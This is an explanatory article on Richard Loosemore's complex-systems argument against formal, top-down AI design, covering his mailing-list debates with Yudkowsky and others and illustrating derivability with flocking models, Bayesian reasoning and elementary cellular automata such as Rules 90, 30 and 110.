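# The complex-systems argument against formal, top-down artificial intelligence

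## The dispute and the terms it uses

The complex-systems argument is an objection to building artificial intelligence (AI) by first working out mathematically what an intelligent machine should do and then choosing mechanisms that satisfy the mathematics. Its proponents hold that intelligent systems are probably among those whose overall behaviour nobody can work out from the rules of their parts. If they are right, a designer who understands every component may still not know what the machine will do until it runs. People would then have to build and judge AI by experiment rather than proof.

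The underlying question is whether someone who knows exactly how the parts of an intelligent system work can work out what the whole will do, and design it on that basis. Engineers can do this for a bridge, where they use the strength of each beam to calculate the load the span will carry. It is much less clear whether anyone could do it for a mind.

Richard Loosemore gave the argument its fullest form between 2005 and 2008, much of it in quarrelsome emails. He first made his case on SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. His chief opponent there was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wanted to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that its makers could rely on to be safe, and thought it could not be built by trial and error.

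The dispute also took place on the AGI mailing list, named for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Ben Goertzel was a central figure in that community. He chairs the AGI conference series and, according to Integral Life's *Ben Goertzel*, once directed research at the Singularity Institute. Years before the dispute, he had developed his own complex-systems theory of mind in *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel, 1997), so he does not fit neatly on either side.

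### Three ways to find out what a flock will do

A flock of birds is a simple example of the problem. Its local rules determine how each bird changes course in response to other birds and its surroundings. Its global behaviour is what the flock does as a whole, such as turning left or splitting in two, described without listing the state of every bird. There are three ways to learn the global behaviour, and not all of them require knowing the local rules.

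One method is simulation, which means applying the local rules to every part, step by step, and watching what happens. Craig Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate flocks without scripting the path of every bird. He gave each simulated bird three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. None of these rules specifies the shape or heading of the whole flock, yet the simulated birds flocked convincingly. However, the computation in Reynolds's program grew with the square of the number of birds, and a run shows only what happens from the chosen starting positions.

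Derivation avoids both costs when it works. It means reasoning from local rules to global behaviour without running the system step by step. The mathematicians Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale made this possible in 2007 with a model that keeps only the velocity-matching rule:

dvᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(xᵢ − xⱼ)(vⱼ − vᵢ)

Here xᵢ and vᵢ are the position and velocity of bird i, N is the number of birds, and φ is the strength of one bird's influence on another, which shrinks with distance. Each bird's velocity drifts towards the velocities of the others. Roman Shvydkoy (2023) sets out the main theorem about the model in *Statistical Approach to Self-Organization*. If influence fades slowly enough that the area under the curve of φ is infinite, every flock settles exponentially fast on a single velocity and stays together, whatever its starting arrangement. That velocity is the average of the starting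 velocities, because the pulls within each pair of birds cancel and leave the average unchanged. Anyone who knows the starting velocities can therefore calculate the final one in advance, however many birds there are.

Now suppose that birds influence each other only within a fixed range. In open sky the theorem fails, because two birds that start out of range and fly apart will never agree on a direction. Shvydkoy considered a space that wraps around, like a video-game screen where whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. He conjectured that almost every starting arrangement there still ends in agreement, and that the exceptions have probability zero. He proved this for two birds, but for larger flocks he proved only that at least two of the birds align. A modest change to the local rule had turned a finished derivation into an open problem, although the behaviour to be derived,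 birds coming to fly the same way, was no more elaborate than before.

Measurement can be done without rules, using only the real system and a way to observe it. For *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues photographed starlings above Rome's main railway station and reconstructed the positions of up to 2,600 birds at a time. Most models of flocking had assumed that a bird responds to every neighbour within a fixed distance. The team compared ten flocking events in which the average gap between nearest neighbours ranged from 0.68 to 1.51 metres. The distance over which birds influenced one another increased with the gap, but each bird still responded to about six or seven neighbours.

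The team then simulated a predator attack. Flocks with a fixed-distance rule most often broke into five pieces, while flocks with a fixed-number rule most often stayed whole. Ten events at one roost are a narrow basis for claims about animals in general. Still, the case is a warning for designers, because modellers had been producing lifelike flocks for years with a local rule that was probably wrong, at least for starlings.

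### Emergent, surprising, underivable

People who discuss such systems often fail to distinguish the claims that a behaviour is emergent, that it is surprising, and that nobody can derive it. Any of these can be true without the others.

Emergent behaviour is global behaviour that no single part has. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats this novelty as the defining feature and adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. By this definition emergence is very common. A lump of gold is shiny, for example, though a single gold atom is not. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a circle. No point on it has a shape, but anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can deduce that the figure is a circle, so the whole has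 a new property that is neither surprising nor underivable.

Surprise, by contrast, depends on the observer. Reynolds enjoyed the "unexpected, pleasant surprises" of his simulated flocks, but his surprise does not show that their behavior can't be derived from their rules. Someone who didn't know the Cucker–Smale theorem might be equally surprised to see a scattered flock settle on one heading.

Only underivability is a problem for a designer who works from mathematics. Philosophers distinguish two degrees of it, the milder of which is weak emergence. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) applies the term to a global state that can be derived from the local rules and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation".

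His standard example is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly under this rule and throws off smaller patterns that glide away. Running it shows that it doesn't grow for ever, but settles after 1,103 steps into shapes that stay still or blink. Under a different rule, a dead cell comes alive as soon as any neighbour is alive, and no cell ever dies. One sentence of reasoning is then enough to show that a single living cell must spread in a steadily growing square.

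Bedau defines weak emergence by which derivations exist, not by which ones people have found. Even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps, a property that computer scientists call computational irreducibility. Weak emergence is therefore hard to establish, because failing to find a shortcut does not show that none exists. In 1997 Bedau wrote that running the R pentomino was the only method "as far as anyone knows", but he dropped that qualification in the later paper.

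Underivable behaviour can still be predictable. Under a version of Conway's rule in which a living cell survives only with exactly three living neighbours, patterns quickly collapse into a few still or blinking shapes. Bedau treats this as a law that people learned by watching many runs. Someone who has watched them can forecast the collapse with confidence, but would still have to run the system to find out exactly which shapes remain.

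Strong emergence is a far more radical idea. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. The only clear case he accepts is consciousness. In his view, the state of the brain still determines the state of consciousness, but through additional laws of nature that physics does not contain. He also uses "weak emergence" differently from Bedau, for behaviour that is merely unexpected given the rules, so two writers can agree that a system is weakly emergent and mean different things.

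The dispute over AI concerns weak emergence in Bedau's sense. An AI system is a computer program, so anyone with the code, the inputs and any random numbers it drew could in principle retrace every step. No one's argument depends on new laws of nature. The disagreement is about whether a designer can know the outcome without going through all the steps.

Yudkowsky challenged Loosemore to name one technical insight from "chaos theory" that had improved anyone's guesses about specific outcomes. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) replied that chaos theory had no relevance to AI and that he had meant something else. He described systems of many simple elements that compute, exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, he wrote, and some freeze soon after they start. A few show orderly global patterns that "do not appear to be derivable" from the local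 rules by any analytic mathematics, and these are the ones he called complex. An airliner is complicated but not complex in this sense, because its designers can calculate how it will fly.

Loosemore's definition is looser than Bedau's in one respect, because "do not appear" is a weaker condition than "cannot". It also concerns regular patterns, whereas Bedau's applies to single outcomes too, such as the fate of the R pentomino. Loosemore warned that if intelligence is complex in this sense, the usual methods of designing AI will fail, a danger he called the complex systems problem.

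### Designing from the top down

The formal, top-down approach starts with a mathematical account of what intelligence should do, then looks for mechanisms that satisfy it. Its oldest version is logic-based AI. Programmers write what the machine should know as sentences in a formal language and add rules of inference. Given "every bird has wings" and "a robin is a bird", the program concludes that a robin has wings. If the sentences are true and the inference rules are sound, every conclusion will be true, and a designer can prove this before the program runs. The proof does not show whether the program will reach any useful conclusion in a reasonable time.

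Bayesian design extends the same ambition to uncertain knowledge. It represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes's theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E depends on how probable H was beforehand and on how likely E would be if H were true. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a one in three chance of having an infection, and a positive test is twice as likely in infected people as in others. After a positive result, the doctor should raise the probability to one in two. An agent can use such probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that does all this with infinite computing power.

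Loosemore accused the Bayesians of mistaking a formula that roughly describes a system for the mechanism inside it. Yudkowsky denied this and compared the mathematics to a measure of aerodynamic lift, which is not a design for an aeroplane but is hard to do without when building one. The two agreed more than their tone suggests, since neither thought Bayes's theorem was a design for an AI. They disagreed about what a designer can know in advance. Yudkowsky had renounced "blind exploration" and resolved to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. Loosemore answered that if working AI systems are complex, absolute guarantees of their safety are impossible.

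Others on SL4 thought that the choice of design could avoid the problem. Michael Wilson (2005) argued in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* that AI systems open to formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would look more like ordinary software than like organisms. In effect, he proposed not building systems that resist derivation, which does not refute the claim that such systems exist. His proposal succeeds only if intelligence is possible without them.

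### How a neural network is trained

Most AI today comes from neither logic nor explicit Bayesian design but from training neural networks. A network is a large collection of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and large models have many billions of them. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training then compares the outputs with a target and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly they match. For a language model the target is usually the next fragment of a real text, and the loss is high when the network gave that fragment a low probability. Calculus yields the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter: which way the loss would move, and how steeply, if that parameter rose a little.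 The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a vast number of examples:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step.

People write this training rule and choose the network's layout, the data and the loss, but they do not write the resulting behaviour. For example, no line of code in a language model contains instructions for translating French. Chalmers made the same point about much smaller networks in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), a newsgroup post written long before the SL4 dispute. He observed that people design such a network only at a low level and hope that interesting abilities will appear, whereas with much of traditional AI "you only get out what you put in".

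That makes neural networks obvious candidates for Loosemore's class, but it does not show that they belong to it. The Cucker–Smale flock also has only low-level rules, yet a theorem gives its final heading.

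## Loosemore's argument from complex systems

Loosemore aimed his argument at designers who choose a method of reasoning first and expect an intelligent machine to follow from it. He made the case in emails to SL4 in September 2005 and again in a long post to the AGI mailing list in 2008. Between the two came a paper, which Loosemore called *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* and published in 2007 in the proceedings of a workshop on artificial general intelligence. His wording shifts from one version to the next, but the steps are roughly these:

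1. Many systems of simple parts that interact and adapt show regular global behaviour that apparently nobody can derive from the local rules.
2. A machine that is intelligent in the real world would probably need parts of this kind, because it has to gather its own knowledge and form its own concepts.
3. Therefore a working intelligence is probably complex, at least in part.
4. Therefore a designer who picks local rules because they resemble the desired global behaviour has no good reason to expect that behaviour.
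5. Therefore nobody can guarantee absolutely, in advance, that the machine will be friendly.

The first two statements are premises and the other three are conclusions. In his emails, Loosemore backed the first premise with a view about mathematics. He wrote that solvable problems are a "pitiably small corner" of all the problems people can write down, and he sided with those who think that many of the rest are impossible, not just hard. His example was the Game of Life. He asked whether anyone could find equations that take in Conway's rule and give back every regular form that arises under it, including the "glider guns" that emit moving patterns, and he was sure that no such equations exist. He may be right, but this is a much harder test than the one faced by a designer, who needs only one arrangement of parts that does a particular job and doesn't need to know everything the parts might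 do.

Loosemore added that systems with very different local rules often show the same global patterns. This makes it hard to infer a mechanism from behaviour, since many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. It also poses a problem for his own argument, because a pattern that appears under many different rules can't depend on most of their details, and a designer might be able to predict it without knowing those details.

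The argument depends more on its premise about intelligence. Loosemore allowed that the core of a Bayesian program might be as predictable as ordinary software, but he expected problems in the rest of the machine, which has to connect internal symbols to things in the world. A programmer can type in the fact that a robin is a bird, but a machine that learns for itself must work out from its camera which patches of colour belong together and which of the resulting things deserve a concept. It must then revise its concept of a bird when it meets a penguin. Loosemore thought this required mechanisms that keep adapting. Whenever people had put such mechanisms into a system, he said, it had become chaotic, dead or complex.

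He also expected that a Bayesian machine, given a few well-structured facts by its programmers, would run well for a while and then gradually stop working. He compared this to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where any small patch looks fine and the misfit appears only as the tiling spreads. A successful demonstration on a small problem would therefore be weak evidence that the design would work on larger ones.

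The conclusion about guarantees needs the further premise that nobody can guarantee a machine's friendliness without deriving its behaviour as a whole. Wilson rejected this premise, arguing that a proof need only show that the machine's goals stay within certain bounds. Loosemore's definition is also too weak to rule out guarantees by itself, because regularities that do not *appear* to be derivable may still be derivable. To rule out guarantees, he needed the stronger view of mathematics, on which no derivation exists, and he asserted that view more than he argued for it.

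### The concept-builders

In a 2008 post to the AGI list, Loosemore illustrated his argument with an invented example. He imagined that evolution, while improving simple nervous systems, happened to produce units he called concept-builders. Each unit constantly battles the others. Most are asleep at any moment, some spawn new units, and some become obsessed with what a small cluster of their neighbours is doing. He called this "organized mayhem".

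An engineer who looked inside would still see a lot of order. One unit would appear to represent the concept of a chair, another being upside down, and another desperation. When units spawned a new one, it would look rather like two existing concepts combining into a third. The engineer would regard the fighting as waste that evolution had failed to remove, and would be tempted to build a tidier version in which every unit has an exact meaning and new concepts form by a clean procedure.

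In Loosemore's story, the tidy version fails because the fighting among the units made the original work. He compared the units to competing species in an ecology, which stay in balance without cooperating. He then gave a less extreme example, in which 99% of the system is understandable and only 1% seems to serve no purpose. The system's intelligence would still collapse without that 1%.

Loosemore said that building the understandable part first and adding the rest later would not work either. There would be no relationship between what the missing mechanisms have to do for the system and what they look like, so the engineer would have no idea where to start. Loosemore imagined a catalogue of all possible mechanisms, any one of which might be the right one. The catalogue might also contain nothing that could make the tidy version work, if only untidy systems can reach human intelligence.

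He gave the designer three choices:

1. Build the tidy version and hope that it works. If the story is true of real minds, it never will. Loosemore thought that many AI researchers were doing this.
2. Build the tidy version and then search for whatever it lacks. This could conceivably succeed, but the search might take a computer the size of a planet and as long as evolution took. Even a billionth of that effort, he wrote, would take forever. He put Goertzel in this group.
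3. Build something as close as possible to the human cognitive system, and adjust its parameters to close the remaining gap. Evolution has already done the hard part of the search, so this could work if the copy is close enough.

He therefore rejected the first two and recommended the third. The example illustrates the danger, but it is not evidence that minds are like this. Its conclusion depends on the claim that a mechanism's form has no relationship to its function, which Loosemore assumed when he constructed the example.

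Loosemore's case against searching also depends on what kind of search the designer can run. Suppose the missing ingredient consists of 30 switches, each of which must be on or off. If the machine shows no improvement until all 30 are right, the designer may have to try 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. If each correct switch makes the machine slightly better, whatever the positions of the others, the designer can flip them one at a time and finish in 30 trials. Neither search requires understanding what the switches do. Gradient descent exploits the second situation. Loosemore's pessimism is justified only if getting some of the useful mechanisms partly right produces no measurable improvement.

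Loosemore prefers copying the human mind, but if the crucial 1% looks meaningless, a designer cannot tell which meaningless-looking details to keep. Copying all of them would be safe but enormously laborious. Copying most of them may not be enough, since a monkey's brain is already quite close to a human one yet does not produce human intelligence.

### Bayes and the epicycles

In the best-known part of his quarrel with Yudkowsky, Loosemore accused the Bayesians of reasoning like Ptolemaic astronomers. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move round a small circle, or epicycle, whose own centre moved round a larger one. An astronomer whose predictions were slightly off could always add another circle. Similarly, Loosemore said, whenever Bayesian inference fell short, the Bayesians insisted that a sufficiently complex Bayesian system would succeed in principle.

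Yudkowsky's comparison with aerodynamic lift answers part of this charge. He wanted the mathematics to measure an intelligence's power, and an engineer can measure lift without mistaking the measurement for a wing. Loosemore also needed a measure, because an experimenter who builds hundreds of candidate systems must be able to tell which ones are more intelligent. But the comparison doesn't explain how to design a machine that scores well on the measure. Aircraft designers can calculate or test a wing's lift before they build the aeroplane, and the two men disagreed about whether anyone could do the same for the parts of a mind.

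Yudkowsky also challenged Loosemore to name three subtleties of real-world intelligence, betting that he could describe how AIXI would handle them, given infinite computing power. AIXI forms its beliefs using Ray Solomonoff's method, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. The method halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Because the method includes every program, AIXI can eventually learn any pattern that a computer could generate.

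Loosemore answered that a follower of Ptolemy would have made exactly the same offer, with an infinite number of epicycles in place of infinite computing power. The mathematics is on his side here. The position of a planet that rides on nested circles is

z(t) = Σₖ cₖ e^(iωₖt)

where z is a point in the plane, written as a complex number, and each term is a motion round one circle. The size of cₖ is the circle's radius, its direction is the starting point, and ωₖ is the speed of rotation. With enough terms, this sum can come as close as anyone likes to any smooth closed path. An astronomer who fits an orbit this way has therefore learned nothing about what moves the planet.

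Loosemore had compared Bayesian probability to epicycles, as a flexible scheme that can fit anything but is wrong about the mechanism. Yudkowsky reversed the analogy in a reply that Loosemore quoted in his next post. He wrote that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. If planets really moved in ellipses but ellipses took too much computation, astronomers would have to use epicycles as an approximation, and they would do it much better if they remembered what they were approximating. In this version, Bayesian probability is the ellipse, and the epicycles are the less computationally demanding methods that a real machine has to use.

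Neither version is quite right, because reasoning, unlike planetary motion, can be done badly. There is therefore a standard for reasoning as well as a set of facts about how particular minds reason. Bayes's theorem could be the correct standard even if no brain contains anything that resembles it. Yudkowsky therefore had the stronger argument about what good reasoning is, and Loosemore had a fair point about mechanisms, which the standard does not supply.

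Yudkowsky did not always keep to the modest claim about measurement. In a later essay, he wrote of seeing through the surface of a thought process to the Bayesian structure underneath, and of knowing that "this cognition too is Bayesian". He added that it always must be. He may have meant only that a mind succeeds to the extent that its beliefs follow the evidence, which is still a claim about measurement. But if he meant that every mind contains something Bayesian, he was making the inference that Loosemore had objected to.

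Loosemore never named a subtlety. He said that he did not dispute what an infinitely large Bayesian computer could do, and that answering the challenge would be like Copernicus arguing over the exact orbit of Mercury. His refusal was reasonable, since a solution that needs infinite computing power is of little use to someone trying to build an AI. He also quoted an astronomy textbook on how weak Copernicus's position had been at first. Copernicus still assumed circular motion, needed at least as many circles as his rivals, and could explain no observation that they could not. He could appeal only to the simplicity and elegance of his theory.

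Loosemore made his own appeal to simplicity. A finished Bayesian machine would have Bayesian rules in its parts and Bayesian reasoning as a whole, but he said that people who study complex systems had never seen such a system behave the same way at both levels. He said the machine would be "an utter freak" and that anyone who believed in it was relying on blind faith.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. Loosemore spoke of a massive body of evidence but did not describe any of it. Researchers choose which complex systems to study partly because their global behaviour is surprising, so a survey of their favourite examples would contain few systems in which the two levels match. The levels do match in some ordinary systems, such as the Cucker–Smale flock, where averaging describes both the single bird and the whole flock. Loosemore could reply that this flock is not complex, because its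 final heading can be derived. But that would make his generalisation nearly true by definition, and he would still have to show that a Bayesian machine would be complex.

Yudkowsky, for his part, kept asking for a prediction about minds that came from complex-systems research. Phil Goetz (2005), in *Terms of Debate for Complex Systems Issues*, had recently suggested some. One was that the number of goals a system has at each level of importance would follow a power law:

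P(s) = k/sᶜ

Here P(s) is the share of goals with importance s, and k and c are constants. If c were 2, goals twice as important would be a quarter as common. Earthquake sizes follow a law of this form. Goetz also suggested that the balance between exploring new hypotheses and exploiting confirmed ones has two critical values, one where a static mind becomes dynamic and another where a dynamic mind becomes unstable. Yudkowsky called Goetz's suggestions the first interesting, falsifiable things he had ever heard anyone say about complex systems and intelligence. Goetz replied that he had just made them up and had no good reason to expect goals to follow a power law.

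Loosemore thought that such requests missed his point, which was that the whole Bayesian programme rested on an assumption about how parts relate to wholes. He didn't think he needed an equation to question that assumption. But Yudkowsky understandably wanted more, because he was deciding how to spend his time and Loosemore was asking him to give up a research programme on the basis of a general pattern, without any numbers.

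### A blog review and a change of emphasis

Abram Demski, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered the argument more patiently when he reviewed the 2007 paper on his blog in March 2008. He accepted its starting point, that mathematics cannot predict the global behaviour of some systems. He had been reading the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who proved that there are infinitely many true mathematical statements of a quite practical kind that a given formal system cannot prove. Demski thought such unprovable statements mattered less for AI than computational irreducibility, where running the process at least gives the answer.

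His example was a program that makes plans. To find the best plan, it has to search many possibilities, and if its designers could predict the result from the rules, they would not need the program. So intelligence does seem to involve irreducible computation. But in this case the irreducibility comes from a logical design, so it is a strange reason to abandon logical design.

The programmers of a route planner, for example, cannot say in advance which roads it will choose between two distant towns, but they can prove that it will always return the shortest route on its map. Loosemore's conclusion requires that they also not know whether the program works.

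Demski then partly agreed with Loosemore. He argued that an exact method often follows logically from the statement of a problem, but an approximation usually does not, and a general intelligence would have to approximate at every step. He concluded that logic suits broad definitions and narrow applications, and that difficult practical problems may need a messier, experimental approach. A commenter was less persuaded, writing that programmers have known since Turing that there is no general way to predict what a program will do, but they still write useful software.

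Loosemore replied that Demski had missed the core of his argument, which was about mechanisms. He wrote that the systems people call complex have similar low-level parts, which he summarised as "tangled and nonlinear". The parts depend on one another in ways that nobody can write down as equations that look solvable. When a system has many such features, he argued, people should strongly expect some of its global behaviour to be regular but impossible to analyse. He entirely rejected inferring that intelligence is complex from the fact that planning is hard, and said that this inference would leave him open to the reply that planning programs keep getting better.

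He then claimed that every proposal for building an intelligent system drifts towards these features, especially once it includes an account of how the system develops. *Do Richard's Four Features of Design Doom Actually Prevent Designability* (Porter, 2008) lists his features as memory, adaptation, identity and non-linearity. As a result, an early design decision might confine a project to a small set of designs that contains no human-level intelligence, without its builders realising it. They would experience this as slow progress on a hard problem, which Loosemore thought was how fifty years of AI research looked.

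Moving from behaviour to mechanisms improves the argument in some ways. A better planning program no longer counts against it. Loosemore can also answer the commenter. Programmers usually let the parts of ordinary software interact only in a few controlled ways, so their success with it is weak evidence about machines whose parts all adapt to one another.

But the new version depends on a count that nobody had made. To know how strong a sign of underivable behaviour tangled mechanisms are, researchers would have to collect systems with those mechanisms, including the uninteresting ones, and count how many behave in ways that nobody has managed to derive. They would first need to agree on which mechanisms qualify. Loosemore admitted that the common element is very hard to define and that no fixed set of features always produces complexity. Designers therefore have a reason to be suspicious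 of a design, but they can't tell from his premise how strong that suspicion should be.

### A claim about risk

Loosemore denied that intelligence is certainly complex or that nobody can build it, though many of his readers took him to be saying one or the other. In a postscript to *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, which gathered his posts a year later, Loosemore (2006) wrote that there were "overwhelming indications" that a full Bayesian machine would turn out to be complex, but that it might not, which would be "extraordinarily interesting". He had also answered "NO!" to the question of whether human-level AI is impossible, and said that he knew of other approaches. In the 2007 paper he proposed systematic experiments on how candidate mechanisms affect a system's performance.

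Loosemore's argument is about which methods will produce AI equal to human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith later started from a similar premise in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, but concluded that such AI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that runs on a computer.

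By 2008 Loosemore was explicitly presenting his argument as one about risk. He asked how likely it is that intelligent systems are complex, and how much the field would lose by ignoring the problem if it turned out to be real. He thought nobody would ever be able to work out the exact risk, so researchers would have to choose without knowing it. Because the danger was so great, he argued, they should assume the problem was real.

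That advice does not follow from the size of one danger alone. Let p be the probability that intelligence is complex, F the cost of pursuing a formal design that cannot succeed, and G the cost of giving up a formal design that would have worked. On this simple reckoning, abandoning formal design is the better bet only if

pF > (1 − p)G

Loosemore had a high p in mind and took F to be decades of wasted research. His opponents worried much more about G. Wilson accepted that the brain is a complex system and that someone with enough computing power, neuroscience or luck could build AI through emergence. He thought it a terrible idea because the result would very probably be hostile to human goals. If G includes such a catastrophe, the inequality can fail even when p is 0.9, because it then holds only if F is more than a ninth as bad as the catastrophe.

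Wilson said that if verifying an AI's goals proved impossible, he would agree that developers should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods they had, though perhaps only after finding ways to enhance human intelligence. He did not want them to dismiss verification before anyone had tried hard to achieve it. Loosemore wanted researchers to stop assuming that a formal approach was possible. A field with more than one team can act on both pieces of advice. How it should divide its effort depends largely on p, which in turn depends on how often people manage to derive the behaviour of systems whose parts interact in tangled ways.

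## When global behaviour can be derived from local rules

Loosemore's first premise is that many systems of simple, interacting parts show regular global behaviour that apparently nobody can derive. His main example, the Game of Life, is a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that are each in one of a few states and all update together at every step. A single rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of nearby cells.

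Cellular automata are good for testing this premise because their parts are fully known. The simplest have one row of cells, each live or dead, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be live or dead in eight combinations, and a rule must give a result for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Stephen Wolfram, who studied these "elementary" automata in the 1980s, numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number. Some are easy to solve with pencil and paper, and at least one can run any computer program.

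### Rule 90: a thousand steps in six jumps

Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. Suppose the row starts with only one live cell, and someone wants to know whether the cell 984 places to its left will be live after 1,000 steps. Filling in every row would take about a million cell updates, but there is a much quicker way.

Put the number 1 in the starting cell and 0 everywhere else, and at each step replace every number with the sum of its two neighbours. This produces Pascal's triangle, with zeros in the gaps. After t steps, the number at position x is 0 if t + x is odd. If t + x is even, it is the binomial coefficient

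C(t, (t + x)/2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Rule 90 does the same addition but keeps only whether each number is odd or even. A cell is therefore live when t + x is even and this coefficient is odd.

For the cell at −984, (1000 − 984)/2 is 8, so the question is whether C(1000, 8) is odd. Nobody has to calculate it, because C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1:

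```
1000 = 1111101000
   8 = 0000001000
```

The only 1 in the lower number has a 1 above it, so the cell is live. The cell at −982 gives k = 9, or 1001 in binary. Its last digit is a 1 below a 0, so that cell is dead.

The binary digits of the step number matter because Rule 90's steps can be combined into jumps whose lengths are powers of two. After two steps, a cell's state depends only on the cells two places to its left and right, because its own earlier state reaches it by two routes and cancels out. In the same way, four steps amount to one jump of four places, and eight steps to one jump of eight. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps, each to the left or the right, lead from the starting cell to every live cell. For example, five jumps left and a final jump right lead to the cell at −984. There are 2⁶ such routes, all ending in different places, so the row has exactly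 64 live cells at step 1,000.

This derivation covers the whole pattern, so the pattern isn't complex in Loosemore's sense, even though it looks intricate. The derivation works because the patterns produced by separate live cells combine in a simple way. If two cells are live at the start, the result is their two separate patterns laid on top of each other, with a dead cell wherever both patterns have a live one.

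### Rule 30: no known shortcut

A small change to the rule removes that advantage. Write 1 for live and 0 for dead, and let a, b and c be the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. The next state is 1 if the following sum is odd:

Rule 90: a + c

Rule 30: a + b + c + bc

The product bc makes the effect of one cell depend on the state of another, so the patterns from two live cells no longer simply combine. From a single live cell, Rule 30 produces regular stripes on the left and apparent disorder elsewhere. The centre column, the history of the starting cell, looks like a series of coin tosses.

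In 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about that column. He asked whether it ever starts to repeat, whether live and dead states are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth entry always takes at least on the order of n operations. Finding it by running the rule takes about n² cell updates. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, he reported that the first billion entries don't settle into repetition and that 500,025,038 of them are live. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*.

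The last question is whether Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no real shortcut to working out what it does. Wolfram has long conjectured that most automata with such complicated behaviour are irreducible, but nobody has proved it for Rule 30. He cites the digits of π as a reason for caution. Until the 1990s, people assumed that the only way to find a distant digit was to compute all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them, although the total effort still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position.

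Mathematicians have derived quite a lot about Rule 30 without finding a shortcut. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating. Her proof uses the fact that *a* appears only once in the formula, on its own, so two adjacent columns determine each column to their left in turn. If both columns ended up repeating, every column to their left would too, which is impossible when the pattern starts from a single live cell.

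*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) adds that no start with a finite, nonzero number of live cells can keep the centre column dead for ever. Rule 90 does allow this. If the only live cells at the start are the two beside the centre, the two halves of the row remain mirror images, so the centre's neighbours always match and it stays dead.

The test for Rule 90 reads binary digits and needs almost no memory. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out an equally simple test for Rule 30. Such a test would be a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of the step number, lowest first, and outputs the state of the centre cell. It would need at least 8,191 states. A larger machine or a different kind of shortcut might still work.

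### Rule 110 and undecidable questions

For Rule 110, it has been proved that no general method can answer certain questions about global behaviour. A live cell dies if both its neighbours are live and otherwise survives, while a dead cell comes alive if its right neighbour is live. The rule produces patterns that move across a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook proved that these collisions can carry out any computation, given the right starting row and unlimited space. A system that can do this is called universal, and the Game of Life is also universal.

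Universal systems are subject to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. If a program H could answer this correctly for every program and input, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs for ever, and if H answers no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers. H is wrong about D, so no program can solve the halting problem for every program and input.

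The same limit applies to Rule 110, because a starting row can encode a program so that a particular pattern appears only if the program stops. No algorithm can determine, for every starting row, whether the pattern will ever appear. This undecidability is a different obstacle from irreducibility. Running an irreducible automaton for a million steps shows what it does at step one million, but if a pattern has not appeared by then, it might still appear later or it might never appear.

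Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of whether a program squares its input. No algorithm can always tell. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, squares the number it was given. The new program squares its input exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could always identify squaring programs would also solve the halting problem.

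These theorems rule out a single method for determining what every program will do, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone can prove that a program consisting of the instruction "multiply the input by itself" squares its input. Programmers can also guarantee that a program will stop by giving every loop a maximum number of repetitions before it begins and allowing no other way of repeating.

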